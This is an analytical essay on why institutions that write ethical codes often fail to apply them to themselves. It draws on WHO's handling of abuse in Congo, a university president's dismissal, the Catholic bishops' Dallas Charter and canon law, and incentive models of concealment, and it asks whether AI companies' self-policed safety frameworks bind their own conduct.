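# Why institutions that issue ethical norms fail to apply them to themselves, and whether AI developers' safety commitments bind their own conduct

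## What it takes for a code to bind its author

Institutions that set ethical rules for others are usually bound by some of those rules themselves. A church writes standards of conduct for its clergy, including its bishops. A university's misconduct policy for staff also applies to the president who announces it. Similarly, since 2023 several companies that build advanced AI have published safety policies for their own models and decided for themselves whether they have complied. Lawyers and economists have long studied such arrangements, mostly as self-regulation, and they disagree about when it works.

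In 2017, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a policy against sexual exploitation and abuse. On 23 April 2019, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a woman came to the WHO office in Beni and said that a WHO doctor had made her pregnant. When the case reached headquarters in Geneva, the head of the ethics office asked whether the woman counted as a "beneficiary" of WHO's aid. A human resources officer answered that she did not, and headquarters opened no investigation. The Independent Commission (2021), a panel that WHO set up to review abuse during the outbreak, concluded that the officials had misread the policy. The policy did not make a preliminary investigation depend on the woman's status, and it bound the organisation as well as individual staff.

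Whether WHO broke its rule is still disputed. UN investigators later found no violation, because WHO officials at the time thought the policy protected only people who received the agency's aid. Three managers who had been on leave went back to work, according to *'Loophole' excuses WHO officials accused of misconduct*, an Associated Press article in The Independent about the confidential UN report.

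WHO is the issuer in this case, the institution that writes and announces the code. Its policy is a self-applied standard, a rule that the issuer is also responsible for enforcing on itself or its own members. An outside enforcer is a court, regulator, parliament or other body that can penalize the issuer without its consent. No outside enforcer took up this case, and the UN investigators came in at WHO's request. WHO's director-general had directly appointed the commission's two co-chairs, and Devex's *UN rapporteurs say WHO failed DRC sexual abuse victims* reported that UN rapporteurs questioned that choice.

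### The five steps of enforcement

A code can constrain its issuer only if someone settles whom it covers, who reports a breach, who investigates, who punishes and who may rewrite the rules. A failure at any one of these steps can leave a breach without consequences. Breakey, in *Building Ethics Regimes*, makes a similar point about individual professionals, who may fail to notice a moral problem, misjudge it, not care enough to act, or lose their nerve.

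Coverage concerns both whom a rule governs and whom it protects. It fails when an exemption or a narrow reading leaves out the people most likely to do harm or to suffer it. This failure is hard to spot from outside because the issuer can truthfully report that nobody broke the rule. In the Beni case, WHO staff told the UN investigators that the beneficiary test might be a loophole.

Reporting fails when witnesses keep quiet, and also when the institution defines a report too narrowly. WHO's director of internal oversight told the commission that one reason for not investigating was that there had been no complaint. The commission considered the woman's visit to the office a complaint, and it criticised a wider habit of rejecting allegations that were not in writing. Many field staff probably had little idea what to do, since 371 of the about 2,800 people WHO deployed took part in training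 on preventing abuse.

An investigation may never start, as in Beni, or it may depend on someone with an interest in the result. *In WHO's Internal Justice System, All Roads Lead to Director General* (Fletcher, 2023) reports that WHO's reforms after the scandal gave the director-general more control over cases. From January 2022 the head of investigations reported directly to him, and he made the final decision on charges. The stated purpose was speed, and an independent oversight committee thought this appropriate for the time being. Insiders told Fletcher that the arrangement could, in theory, let a director-general go easier on senior allies.

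Punishment fails when a breach has no consequence, or one too mild and private to deter anyone. WHO let the doctor's contract expire in May 2019, and officials at headquarters cited his private settlement with the woman as a reason not to pursue the matter further. The commission pointed out that the policy did not allow a case to be closed because a contract had expired or the parties had settled. Fletcher found that, as of March 2023, WHO had reported no disciplinary action against any staff over the abuse in Congo.

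The power to amend a rule can undo the other four steps. An issuer can loosen a standard that has begun to bind it, or leave a known gap open by not amending the rule. In February 2018, more than a year before the woman came to the office in Beni, a memorandum warned WHO's director-general that the policy might not protect people outside the organization's aid programmes, and recommended a revision. WHO's legal counsel knew of no reply. WHO broadened its definition of a beneficiary in 2021, and its 2023 policy extends to members of the public wherever its staff operate.

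The University of Michigan went through all five steps in a few months. In July 2021 it barred supervisors from starting intimate relationships with people they supervise. The university's *U-M overhauls its approach to addressing sexual misconduct* reports that its president, Mark Schlissel, outlined the reforms to the regents, its governing board. On 8 December someone complained anonymously that Schlissel was himself in a relationship with a subordinate. The regents hired an outside investigator and dismissed him on 15 January 2022. Because he was dismissed for cause, he lost the exit package he had negotiated, according to The Michigan Daily's *UMich President Mark Schlissel fired for inappropriate relationship with employee*.

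This is good evidence that a board can apply a code to an institution's leader, though the circumstances were favourable. Schlissel had already announced that he would leave in 2023, and he had annoyed the regents over a property development in Detroit, so removing him was easier than removing a popular president would have been. It is also a little unclear how much the new policy contributed to his removal. In their letter, which the University of Michigan published, the regents cited conduct inconsistent with "promoting the dignity and reputation of the university", wording that closely follows a clause in his contract.

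### Three ways a rule stops binding

When enforcement breaks down, an issuer may never apply the rule, apply it only to junior members, or rewrite it once following it becomes a burden.

Professional codes commonly contain rules that are never enforced. In *The Dead Parrot*, Arthurs (1995), who had helped govern Ontario's lawyers, judged that many, if not most, chapters of the Canadian Bar Association's code never led to discipline. Lawyers got into serious trouble for crimes such as theft and fraud, for breaches of fiduciary duty, for illness or addiction that left them unable to practise, and for ignoring letters from their regulator. Nobody lost a licence for failing to improve the administration of justice, although the code made that a duty.

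Arthurs also found that discipline fell mostly on lawyers who worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers tend to have less standing in the profession than partners in elite firms, and he argued that the group that controls the governing body decides which offences count as serious. Unequal punishment does not by itself prove unfair enforcement, however. Small practices run on thin margins, which may give their lawyers more reason to break the rules, and Arthurs accepted that temptation varies with the kind of practice.

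Rewriting is the hardest of the three to judge, since institutions often have good reasons to change a rule. WHO's changes after 2021, for example, made its standard stricter. Timing and direction are probably the best clues. A rule that an issuer loosens just as it is about to constrain it deserves more suspicion than one it revises when little is at stake. An issuer can also leave the text alone and replace the people who apply it. In 2011 Arizona's governor, alleging partisan bias, and the state senate removed the chair of the state's independent commission on electoral districts. Only an outside enforcer can correct this kind of move, as the state's supreme court did when it reinstated her within weeks.

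### Judging one's own case

The classic objection to self-applied standards is the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in their own case. It appears in Roman law, and its leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. The judge, Edward Coke, held that a college of physicians with statutory power to punish unlicensed practice could not be both judge and party.

Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. Some disputes have no impartial judge. Anyone who rules on the limits of a supreme court's power, including the court itself, has a stake in the answer. In other disputes, a neutral judge would know too little, because the people with an interest in a decision also have the strongest reason to learn about it. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in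 Withrow v. Larkin, a challenge to a state board that both investigated doctors and ruled on their cases.

A code binds its author less reliably when the greatest sacrifice it requires comes late, or only once. Players in local tennis tournaments, for example, call their own lines in the early rounds because organisers cannot afford referees for every match. Each player can retaliate against a bad call, which keeps both fairly honest for a while. Vermeule expects this arrangement to weaken towards the end of a match, when the points matter most and little time is left to retaliate.

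Economists make a more positive case for self-regulation, which Ogus (1997) sets out in *Self-Regulation* in terms of costs. Insiders know the work, so they can write and interpret rules more cheaply than a government could. They can also monitor compliance more cheaply, partly because colleagues trust them, and amend rules without a long formal process. A professional body also has a selfish reason to enforce its rules, since one member's bad work damages the reputation of the rest.

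Supporters add that people accept rules more readily when the rules are their own. Sanders (1993) argues in *Honor Among Thieves* that professionals follow their codes partly out of pride, because they see the codes as an expression of their calling. He also discusses the philosopher Michael Davis's view that a code solves a coordination problem, because an engineer can more easily refuse to cut corners if she expects other engineers to refuse too. Both accounts are plausible arguments about what codes are for, but neither author measured compliance.

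The main reply is that self-regulators can have the knowledge and power to act but lack the will. Arthurs thought Canadian law societies had plenty of knowledge and power and still would not discipline incompetent lawyers. Studies that Ogus surveys found that self-regulators in advertising and commodity exchanges became aggressive only when they saw a threat of government intervention. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, considers self-regulation undesirable where "the potential for institutional self-interest is too great".

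It seems to me that the economic case weakens further when the issuer itself is the suspect.

A professional body protects its other members when it expels a dishonest one, but if its own leaders have broken the rule, the people in charge of enforcing it have the most to lose. Ogus distinguishes collective self-regulation from literal self-regulation, in which a firm's management sets standards for itself. He sees no need for these internal standards to have legal force if customers are well informed, suppliers compete and third parties aren't harmed. The last condition seems not to hold for AI developers, whose safety policies are largely about harm to third parties.

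### Who holds authority

In the Catholic Church, the pope has supreme power to make law, govern and judge, and under canon law nobody may judge him. Each diocesan bishop holds similar powers within his diocese and answers to the pope, who alone may try a bishop on a criminal charge under church law. A priest depends on his bishop for his post and usually his living. National conferences of bishops coordinate policy but generally need Rome's approval to make binding law. The American bishops needed it for the norms that accompanied the Dallas Charter, their 2002 code on child sexual abuse.

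The Church of England spreads authority more widely. The monarch is its supreme governor, and a General Synod of bishops, clergy and laity makes its law, though the most important kind needs Parliament's approval. The two archbishops have limited power over other bishops, and bishops have limited power over parish priests, many of whom have strong protection against removal. Parishes, dioceses and national bodies share responsibility for safeguarding, the British term for protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Under the disciplinary law of 2003, a complaint against a priest went to the bishop, and one against a bishop went to an archbishop.

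Doctors answer to several bodies. A professional association writes an ethical code, but membership is usually voluntary and an expelled doctor keeps the licence to practise. A licensing board has statutory power to revoke that licence. A hospital decides who may treat patients on its premises, and relies heavily on doctors to review one another's work. None of these bodies routinely polices the association. The Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam* reported that in 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's home health products for a share of sales, then called the decision "an error" after critics and some members protested. Backing out led to a lawsuit, which the association settled for about $10 million, according to California Healthline's *AMA*, and its House of Delegates adopted 12 principles to prevent a repeat.

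A university's governing board appoints and can dismiss the president. Voters elect the University of Michigan's board, while the trustees of many private universities choose their own successors. Administrators control budgets and most staff, but professors judge one another's scholarship, and tenure makes them hard to dismiss. In the United States, the university that employs a scientist normally handles the first inquiry into research misconduct, which federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

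An AI company concentrates these roles in one firm. Its frontier safety framework is a published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Such frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stated safeguards in place. Employees write the framework and run many of the tests, and executives decide whether to release the model. The board can normally replace the chief executive, and the company can generally amend the framework on its own authority. Unless a law or contract brings in somebody else, all five steps of enforcement stay with the company's employees and board members.

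### The sampling problem

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from inquiries, lawsuits and journalism, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. A bishop who promptly reports a colleague, or a company that quietly delays a product because of its own safety tests, may leave no public trace. The known cases therefore cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the times the rule held. They also cannot give an upper limit on that rate, because the best-concealed failures never reach an inquiry.

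Complaint figures are hard to interpret. WHO received 491 complaints in 2022, up from 166 in 2021, and its director-general took the rise as a sign of trust in the reformed system. He may be right, but more misconduct would also increase complaints. Arthurs found the same ambiguity when lawyers from elite Canadian firms began to appear in disciplinary cases. He considered it equally tenable that financial pressure had driven more of them to misconduct and that misconduct had always been as common at these firms but had become harder to hide.

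Individual cases are better evidence of how failures happen, including which step failed, who could have prevented it, and what they would have lost by doing so. Estimating a rate requires a known population, such as all the doctors in a survey who had seen an incompetent colleague, or all the proven findings that reached a tribunal in a given year.

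## Why an issuer gains by not enforcing its own rule

A leader who learns that someone in the institution has broken its code can admit the breach or keep quiet. A simple calculation shows why leaders often lose less by keeping quiet, even if they sincerely believed in the rule when the institution adopted it.

### A model of concealment

Suppose that admitting a breach now costs A. This includes compensation, bad press and lost donations, and today's leaders feel all of it because they are in office when it happens. If they conceal the breach and it comes out later, the institution suffers a larger cost, D, because the public then learns of the cover-up as well. The probability that it comes out is p. Today's leaders bear only a share of the later damage, s, since some of them will have retired or moved on. Leaders who consider only their own costs will conceal the breach when:

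A > p × s × D

With the invented values A = 10, D = 100 and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 50 × p, so concealment has the smaller expected loss when p is below 0.2. A leader who puts the chance of exposure at one in ten compares a certain loss of 10 with an expected loss of 5 and keeps quiet.

The institution as a whole bears all of the damage, so its s is 1 and it gains from concealment only while p is below 0.1, a range in which its leaders gain too. Between 0.1 and 0.2, leaders gain by hiding a breach that their institution would do better to admit. At p = 0.15, for example, the expected loss from concealment is 15 for the institution and 7.5 for its leaders. In this range, leaders who say they kept quiet to protect the institution are protecting themselves and leaving it worse off. The formula does not include harm to victims unless the leaders care about it or somebody outside turns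 it into a loss for the issuer.

Short terms of office give leaders more reason to hide a breach. Suppose a hidden breach has a 2% chance of coming out each year and would then do 100 units of damage, while admitting it would do 10. Over 30 years the chance of exposure is about 45%, so the institution's expected loss is about 45. A leader with five years left faces a chance of just under 10%. If she bears all of the damage while in office and none afterwards, her expected loss is about 9.6, slightly less than the 10 from admitting the breach. If she stays silent, her successor would have to admit that silence too, which increases the damage from disclosure, but could blame the previous leadership, which reduces it. Disclosure is probably easiest in a new leader's first months, before the new leader also becomes responsible for the silence.

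Several common reforms lead leaders to prefer admission at a lower probability of exposure. Each row below changes one number from the starting point.

| Reform | Changed value | Concealment pays while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | A = 10, D = 100, s = 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Leaders can lose pay or pensions for a cover-up after they leave | s = 0.9 | 0.11 |
| A court or regulator doubles the cost of a cover-up | D = 200 | 0.10 |
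| Prompt disclosure earns a lighter penalty | A = 4 | 0.08 |

Whistleblower protection and outside audits raise p without changing this threshold. If p goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the leaders' expected loss rises from 5 to 15, which is more than they would lose by admission.

Heavier penalties for a cover-up achieve little when exposure is unlikely. At p = 0.05, D would have to exceed 400 before the leaders preferred to admit the breach. Lighter penalties for disclosed breaches may also encourage more breaches, because leaders risk less by committing them. Public anger makes admission more attractive only if it raises the penalty for a cover-up (D) proportionally more than the penalty for a confession (A). If it doubles both, the threshold stays at 0.2.

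The University of Michigan's dismissal of its president fits the model fairly well. A was low because he was already due to leave, and the anonymous complaint had raised p.

The model is crude. Leaders rarely know p, and many care about victims or about the rule itself. They can also avoid the choice by never finding out what happened. Leaders who do not investigate have less to conceal, and if the breach emerges later, ignorance usually looks better than a cover-up. The model therefore probably understates the appeal of doing nothing.

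### When rivals ignore the rule

Competition affects whether an issuer follows its own rule. Suppose that keeping a safety rule is worth 10 to a company, because customers trust it more and it avoids accidents. Keeping the rule costs 6 if rivals also keep it and 14 if they don't, because some customers then leave for cheaper or faster products. The company comes out 4 ahead in the first case and 4 behind in the second. Such companies will keep the rule if each is confident that the others will too, and a credible shared code could give them that confidence.

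The situation is harder if a company can gain more than 4 by breaking the rule while its rivals keep it. A company then does better by breaking the rule, whatever the others do, so a shared promise will not hold without an enforcer. Outsiders often have difficulty telling which situation an industry is in, and a company that wants to drop a burdensome rule has an incentive to claim that its industry is in the harder one.

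Some issuers respond with an escape clause, which lets them relax a rule in stated circumstances, such as when a rival doesn't follow it. This is a reasonable way to avoid being the only company the rule puts at a disadvantage, and Anthropic has made this kind of competition argument about its own safety commitments. The clause is weak because the issuer usually decides for itself whether the circumstances have arisen, at a time when it would profit from deciding that they have.

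### Promises that lose their purpose

An issuer can also lose its reason to enforce a rule just because time has passed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, its best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams and levees.

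The mathematics behind the example covers two periods, and people's choices in the first depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government that waits until the second period to pick the best available policy treats those earlier choices as fixed, so it ignores the later policy's effect on them. Unless that effect happens to be zero, the government does worse than if it had been able to bind itself. In Kydland and Prescott's model of monetary policy, a government that decides afresh each period gets higher inflation and no reduction in unemployment.

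Ethical codes work similarly. An institution gains much of a code's benefit early, when parents trust a church with their children or a legislature decides that it does not need to regulate a profession. Parents and legislators have already made those decisions by the time a senior figure breaks the code. Punishing him harms the institution immediately and wins back little of the trust it earned by announcing the code.

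Kydland and Prescott assume that the government wants what is best for society and considers the whole future. They trace the failure to the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision-makers take earlier expectations into account. The people who write a code may likewise be sincere and still not follow it, so their sincerity is weak evidence of what they or their successors will do later.

Unlike house-builders, who can see whether the government has built levees before, parishioners and patients usually cannot see how an institution handles complaints, and they may go on trusting it for decades. An issuer in that position keeps the benefit of its promise without enforcing it, and has little reason to want to be bound by it.

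An issuer that does want to be believed needs a credible commitment, a promise that it will still have reason to keep, or be unable to break, when keeping it goes against its interests. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in his work on bargaining, where a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. A university could commit itself by giving complainants a contractual right to an outside investigator, or by requiring an independent body's consent before it amends the policy. Such commitments reduce flexibility, and a rule that the issuer cannot change will sometimes force a bad decision in a case that nobody foresaw.

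### Codes for show and codes for status

An issuer can benefit from a code without hiding any particular breach. Since the 1970s, sociologists have used the term "decoupling" for when an organisation maintains a formal policy for outsiders to see but follows other rules in daily practice. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum describes organisations that gain legitimacy this way while carrying on with "business as usual".

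Decoupling arises because organisations have to satisfy different people. Accreditors, donors and courts expect a hospital to have an ethics policy and a committee to oversee it. The staff have patients to treat, and following every procedure might slow them down. Close inspection would only document the gap between policy and practice, so the theory predicts that such organisations will inspect themselves lightly and measure activity, such as how many staff attended a course, rather than results. Outsiders often cooperate. Trustees and accrediting agencies may accept a policy at face value because checking costs money and suggests distrust.

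In the concealment model, decoupling lowers p even if nobody decides on a cover-up. It doesn't require cynicism either, since employees may believe in the policy and work conscientiously because of it. The theory is more useful for describing the problem than for measuring how common it is. Boxenbaum noted that scholars had long given decoupling little attention, although this had begun to change.

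Status gives professions a further reason to publish codes. In a 1983 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Andrew Abbott compared professional codes and found that they are universal among professions, focus on individuals and emphasise duties to colleagues. He also found that ethics goes together with standing inside the profession, and that enforcement depends on how visible an offence is. Traditional explanations are that codes protect clients who cannot judge expert work, or that they protect a profession's monopoly. Abbott added a third, that codes are directly about status, both within the profession and in the eyes of the public.

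According to *Development of Medical Ethics*, a sociological history, English doctors tried to write and enforce a code after the patronage system broke down, and these attempts moved the profession towards control by colleagues. In *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics*, Willard argues that professional success depends on appearing righteous, and that professionals may discover that the appearance is enough.

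The status account predicts selective enforcement better than it predicts no enforcement. A profession that wants public respect has to punish offences that the public can see, but gains little by searching for the rest. Arthurs found roughly this pattern among Canadian lawyers. A code written for individual practitioners also has little bearing on decisions their association makes as a body, such as the American Medical Association's deal with Sunbeam.

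### Do ethicists behave better?

These incentives might matter less if people who work on ethics behaved better than everyone else. Ethics professors are a useful test because they study and teach moral rules. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, reviewed 18 measures of their conduct, nearly all of which compared them with other philosophers or with professors in other fields. Fifteen of the main comparisons showed no statistically significant difference, and two measures of charitable giving gave mixed results. Ethicists did worse on the remaining measure, if missing library books are a fair guide. At leading academic libraries, 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

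Direct observation is more persuasive here than self-reports. The researchers sent professors more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59%, and professors in other fields 58%. Across 17 of the 18 measures combined, ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.5 to +0.8 percentage points, so a large overall difference in conduct of this kind is unlikely.

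Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the same two researchers surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Across all the issues, the correlation between what people thought right and what they did was weak in every group, at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

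Professors were also poor judges of their own compliance. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes a finding that professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered an average of 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent. This is a reason to be cautious about any institution that certifies its own good behaviour.

Most of the norms examined are minor, such as clearing cups after a conference session, and nobody tested how ethicists respond to serious wrongdoing by a colleague. When Schwitzgebel and Rust wrote their review, all of the research came from their own group. The comparison also cannot show how the same people would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Despite these weaknesses, the evidence suggests that expertise in ethics is a poor reason to excuse anyone from outside checks.

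### Moral licensing

Some psychologists have proposed that good conduct can make later conduct worse, an effect they call moral licensing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe two versions in *Licensing via Credentials*. With moral credits, good deeds build up a balance that a person can draw on to offset bad ones. Moral credentials change how a doubtful act looks, so someone with a record of fairness can make a questionable choice without seeming prejudiced. If either version applied to institutions, publishing a code might itself make their conduct laxer.

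In the best-known experiments, Monin and Miller (2001) showed some participants an outstanding job candidate who was black or female, and showed others an outstanding white man. The first group later expressed stronger preferences for white or male workers in a different hiring scenario. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) estimated the average effect across the literature at d = 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that the published studies overstate the effect.

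Recent replications have mostly failed. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment with 932 participants, the effect was close to zero for race (d = 0.02 to 0.08) and was the reverse of the prediction for gender (d = −0.50 to −0.38). Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of studies that could run online, with 2.5 times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which good behaviour leads to more good behaviour, and 72% showed no effect.

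Two newer meta-analyses suggest licensing may still occur under narrower conditions. One of them, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants. It found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and the effect was small (g = 0.25, on a scale similar to d).

Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, examined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a larger moral licensing effect when other people were watching (g = 0.65) than when nobody was (g = 0.13). Correcting for publication bias reduced the first figure to 0.51 and the second to about zero. They suggest that people relax once they have earned a good reputation with somebody, which would also account for the failures online.

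This last result is the most relevant to institutions, because a public code is issued in front of an audience. But it is fragile, since the figure for observed behaviour comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.79. In an exploratory test, Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that concern for reputation changed how credentials worked. The experiments also studied individuals, whose decisions are very different from an institution's response to a scandal. Licensing is too uncertain to explain much of why codes go unenforced, and the concealment model does not depend on it.

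### The case for public codes

Defenders of public codes argue that people internalise the standards they announce. Laboratory evidence supports this view at least as strongly as it supports licensing. Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had agreed to a small request to help others were more likely to agree to a larger one later, and this consistency effect (g = 0.44) was larger than the licensing effect. In one of these experiments, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

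However, findings from a blood drive may not apply to a bishop or chief executive who must punish a friend. Evidence on moral persuasion in general "remains mixed", according to the meta-analysis *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026). Field studies of self-regulating industries test the question more directly than experiments on individuals do.

A second defence of publishing a code works even if nobody internalises it. Critics can cite the code to accuse an institution of breaking its own promise, without first having to establish what the standard should be. The commission that investigated WHO could measure officials against WHO's own policy. In the model, this raises D, because exposure now reveals a broken promise as well as the harm. If D rises from 100 to 150 and nothing else changes, concealment is the better choice only while p is below about 0.13. But a code can also make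 a confession more embarrassing. If A rises from 10 to 15 at the same time, the threshold returns to 0.2.

Critics also need a text that clearly applies to the conduct they criticize, as the dispute over WHO's term "beneficiary" showed. An issuer that expects critics to quote its code therefore has a reason to write it narrowly.

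## Churches: whether the rules cover those who wrote them

In June 2002 the Catholic bishops of the United States met in Dallas, five months after The Boston Globe began to report how the Archdiocese of Boston had moved abusive priests from parish to parish. They adopted the Charter for the Protection of Children and Young People, usually called the Dallas Charter. Its main penalty applied to priests and deacons. The scandal was largely about how bishops had handled complaints, but the charter set no penalty for bishops who mishandled them again.

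### What the Dallas Charter required

The charter set strict rules for priests and deacons. A single act of sexual abuse of a minor, however long ago, meant permanent removal from ministry once the cleric admitted it or the church established it. Dioceses had to report allegations to the civil authorities if the alleged victim was still a minor, and to tell adult complainants that they could go to the police. Each diocese also had to check the backgrounds of staff and volunteers, accept regular audits, and set up a review board with a lay majority to advise the bishop on allegations.

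That December, Rome approved companion norms that gave the charter's main disciplinary provisions the force of church law. The rest of the charter was a promise among bishops, so when the Diocese of Lincoln, Nebraska, refused to take part in the audits for about a decade, the bishops' conference could do little more than record the refusal.

The charter also created a National Review Board of lay Catholics, which commissioned a study of the abuse from John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York. *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors* (2004) is still the closest there is to a full count of accused American priests. The bishops paid for it. Church officials searched their own files and filled in questionnaires on each diocese, each accused priest and each alleged victim. The 195 dioceses that responded had 97% of the country's diocesan priests, and the religious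 orders that responded had about 80% of the priests in such orders. An accounting firm handled the forms first so that the researchers could not tell which diocese had sent them.

John Jay College counted 4,392 priests with allegations dating from 1950 to 2002, excluding allegations that accusers had withdrawn or that the church knew to be false. This was about 4% of the priests who served in that period. They had 10,667 accusers, and 149 priests, each with more than ten allegations, accounted for 27% of that total.

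According to the files, somebody had contacted the police about 640 of the priests, or 14%. The figure covers contact by anyone, including victims and their families, so it is an upper limit on the share that bishops reported. Bishops were not responsible for every case that went unreported. About a third of the allegations arrived only in 2002 and 2003, and more than a quarter came over 30 years after the alleged abuse began, when prosecution was often impossible. The police investigated nearly all of the reports they received, and 226 led to criminal charges.

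The study could not count complaints that dioceses never wrote down. It also left out the names of dioceses, which protected victims and probably made bishops more willing to answer, but meant that nobody could use the data to compare bishops' records. The researchers could describe accused priests by age, post and decade of ordination, but could not identify any bishop who had kept an accused man in his job.

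### Why the bishops left themselves out

An early draft of the charter referred to "clerics", which in church law includes bishops. The drafters changed the word to "priests and deacons". William Lori, a bishop on the drafting committee, said in 2018 that disciplining bishops was outside the charter's scope. The canon-law argument is that only the pope may try a bishop and a national conference has no authority to punish its own members, so any penalty it set for them would have had no legal effect.

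This is correct, but it is only part of the explanation, because the conference also lacked the power to change the church's ordinary procedures for priests. It asked Rome to approve special norms, and Rome agreed, even allowing a way around the time limit on old offences. The bishops could have asked for a rule about themselves in the same request. They could also have made promises that need no legal power, such as letting a lay board publish its opinion of how a bishop had handled a case. In November 2002 they did adopt a separate statement, with no penalty attached, in which they undertook to apply the charter's requirements to themselves and to pass on accusations against bishops to the pope's ambassador.

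Bernard Law, the archbishop of Boston, resigned that December after dozens of his priests publicly called on him to do so. The charter did not require him to resign, and in 2004 the pope put him in charge of a major basilica in Rome.

The case of Robert Finn, bishop of Kansas City–St. Joseph in Missouri, is better evidence of the gap because it arose after the charter was in place. In 2012 a judge convicted him of failing to report suspected child abuse, after his diocese had learned of disturbing photographs of girls on a priest's computer. The charter required dioceses to report such suspicions. Even after a court had established the breach, the bishops' code gave the conference no way to act on it. Finn remained in office until 2015.

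### How the charter worked on priests

Bishops did enforce the charter against priests. By early 2004 they had removed hundreds of priests and deacons from ministry, some of them over a single incident several decades old. Recent audits have usually counted between 15 and 40 allegations a year from people who were still minors, while adults have made far more about earlier decades.

It is harder to say how much abuse the charter prevented. In the data from John Jay College, more of the alleged abuse took place in the 1970s than in any other decade, and priests ordained after 1979 accounted for 10.7% of the allegations. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come well before 2002, too early for the charter to have caused it. Late reporting might explain some of the apparent fall. Fewer than 13% of the allegations were made in the year the abuse began, and someone abused in 2005 may not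 come forward until the late 2030s. However, the abuse alleged in 2002 and 2003 was spread across the decades in much the same way as the abuse alleged earlier, which suggests that the decline was mostly real.

The audits are also weaker evidence than they look, since auditors depend heavily on what a diocese chooses to show them. The Archdiocese of Philadelphia had passed its audits when a grand jury reported in 2011 that as many as 37 accused priests were still in ministry. The archdiocese suspended more than 20 priests within weeks. Unlike the auditors, the grand jury could subpoena files.

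Many priests thought the bishops enforced the charter too readily. A bishop could put a priest on leave because an allegation seemed "credible", a word the charter did not define, then announce the decision to the press and leave the priest waiting for years. In 2004 Avery Dulles, a theologian and cardinal, pointed out that the American bishops had criticised rigid sentencing in the secular courts only two years before they adopted a rigid penalty for their own priests at Dallas. Priests also noticed that the bishops were exempt. A bishop risked little by removing an accused priest and usually won public approval for it.

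These complaints are partly justified. A penalty without exceptions leaves less room for favouritism, which was the bishops' main failing before 2002, but it treats very different offences alike and makes a mistaken finding more damaging. People also accept such a penalty more easily from someone who is subject to it.

### McCarrick and the law on bishops

Theodore McCarrick, the archbishop of Washington, was one of the bishops' most prominent spokesmen at Dallas. Later that decade, dioceses in New Jersey paid settlements to two men who said he had abused them when they were seminarians or young priests. The charter did not apply to either complaint, because the men were adults at the time of the alleged abuse and McCarrick was a bishop.

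An accusation involving a minor finally ended his career. In June 2018 the Archdiocese of New York, on instructions from Rome, announced that its review board had found credible a claim that McCarrick abused a teenage altar server in the early 1970s. He resigned as a cardinal in July, and the Vatican expelled him from the priesthood the following February. The Vatican's 2020 report on the case found that three New Jersey bishops had given Rome inaccurate or incomplete information about him before his promotion to Washington.

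In 2015 Pope Francis approved a tribunal to judge bishops who mishandled abuse cases, but the Vatican never set it up. In November 2018 the American bishops were about to vote on standards of conduct for themselves and on a commission, with lay members, to investigate complaints against bishops, when the Vatican told them to delay the vote. In May 2019 Francis issued *Vos estis lux mundi* ("You are the light of the world"), a law for the whole church that covers bishops who commit abuse or who obstruct or avoid an investigation. He made it permanent in 2023.

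Under this law, a report about a bishop goes to Rome and normally to the metropolitan, the archbishop who presides over a group of neighbouring dioceses. If Rome agrees, the metropolitan investigates, with the help of lay experts if he chooses. He sends his findings and opinion to a Vatican department, which decides how to proceed. Only the pope can remove a bishop from office. If someone accuses the metropolitan, the senior bishop among his neighbours takes the case. The law does not require anyone to publish the findings or the penalty, or to disclose that an investigation took place.

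The 2019 law closed the gap in coverage but gave the investigation to a colleague of the accused. An inquiry shortly before it took effect shows the risk of this arrangement. Lori, by then archbishop of Baltimore, investigated Michael Bransfield, a bishop in West Virginia, at the pope's request. The report he sent to Rome left out the names of senior clerics who had accepted cash gifts from Bransfield, including his own. After The Washington Post revealed this, Lori gave back $7,500 and said he would include the names if he were doing it again.

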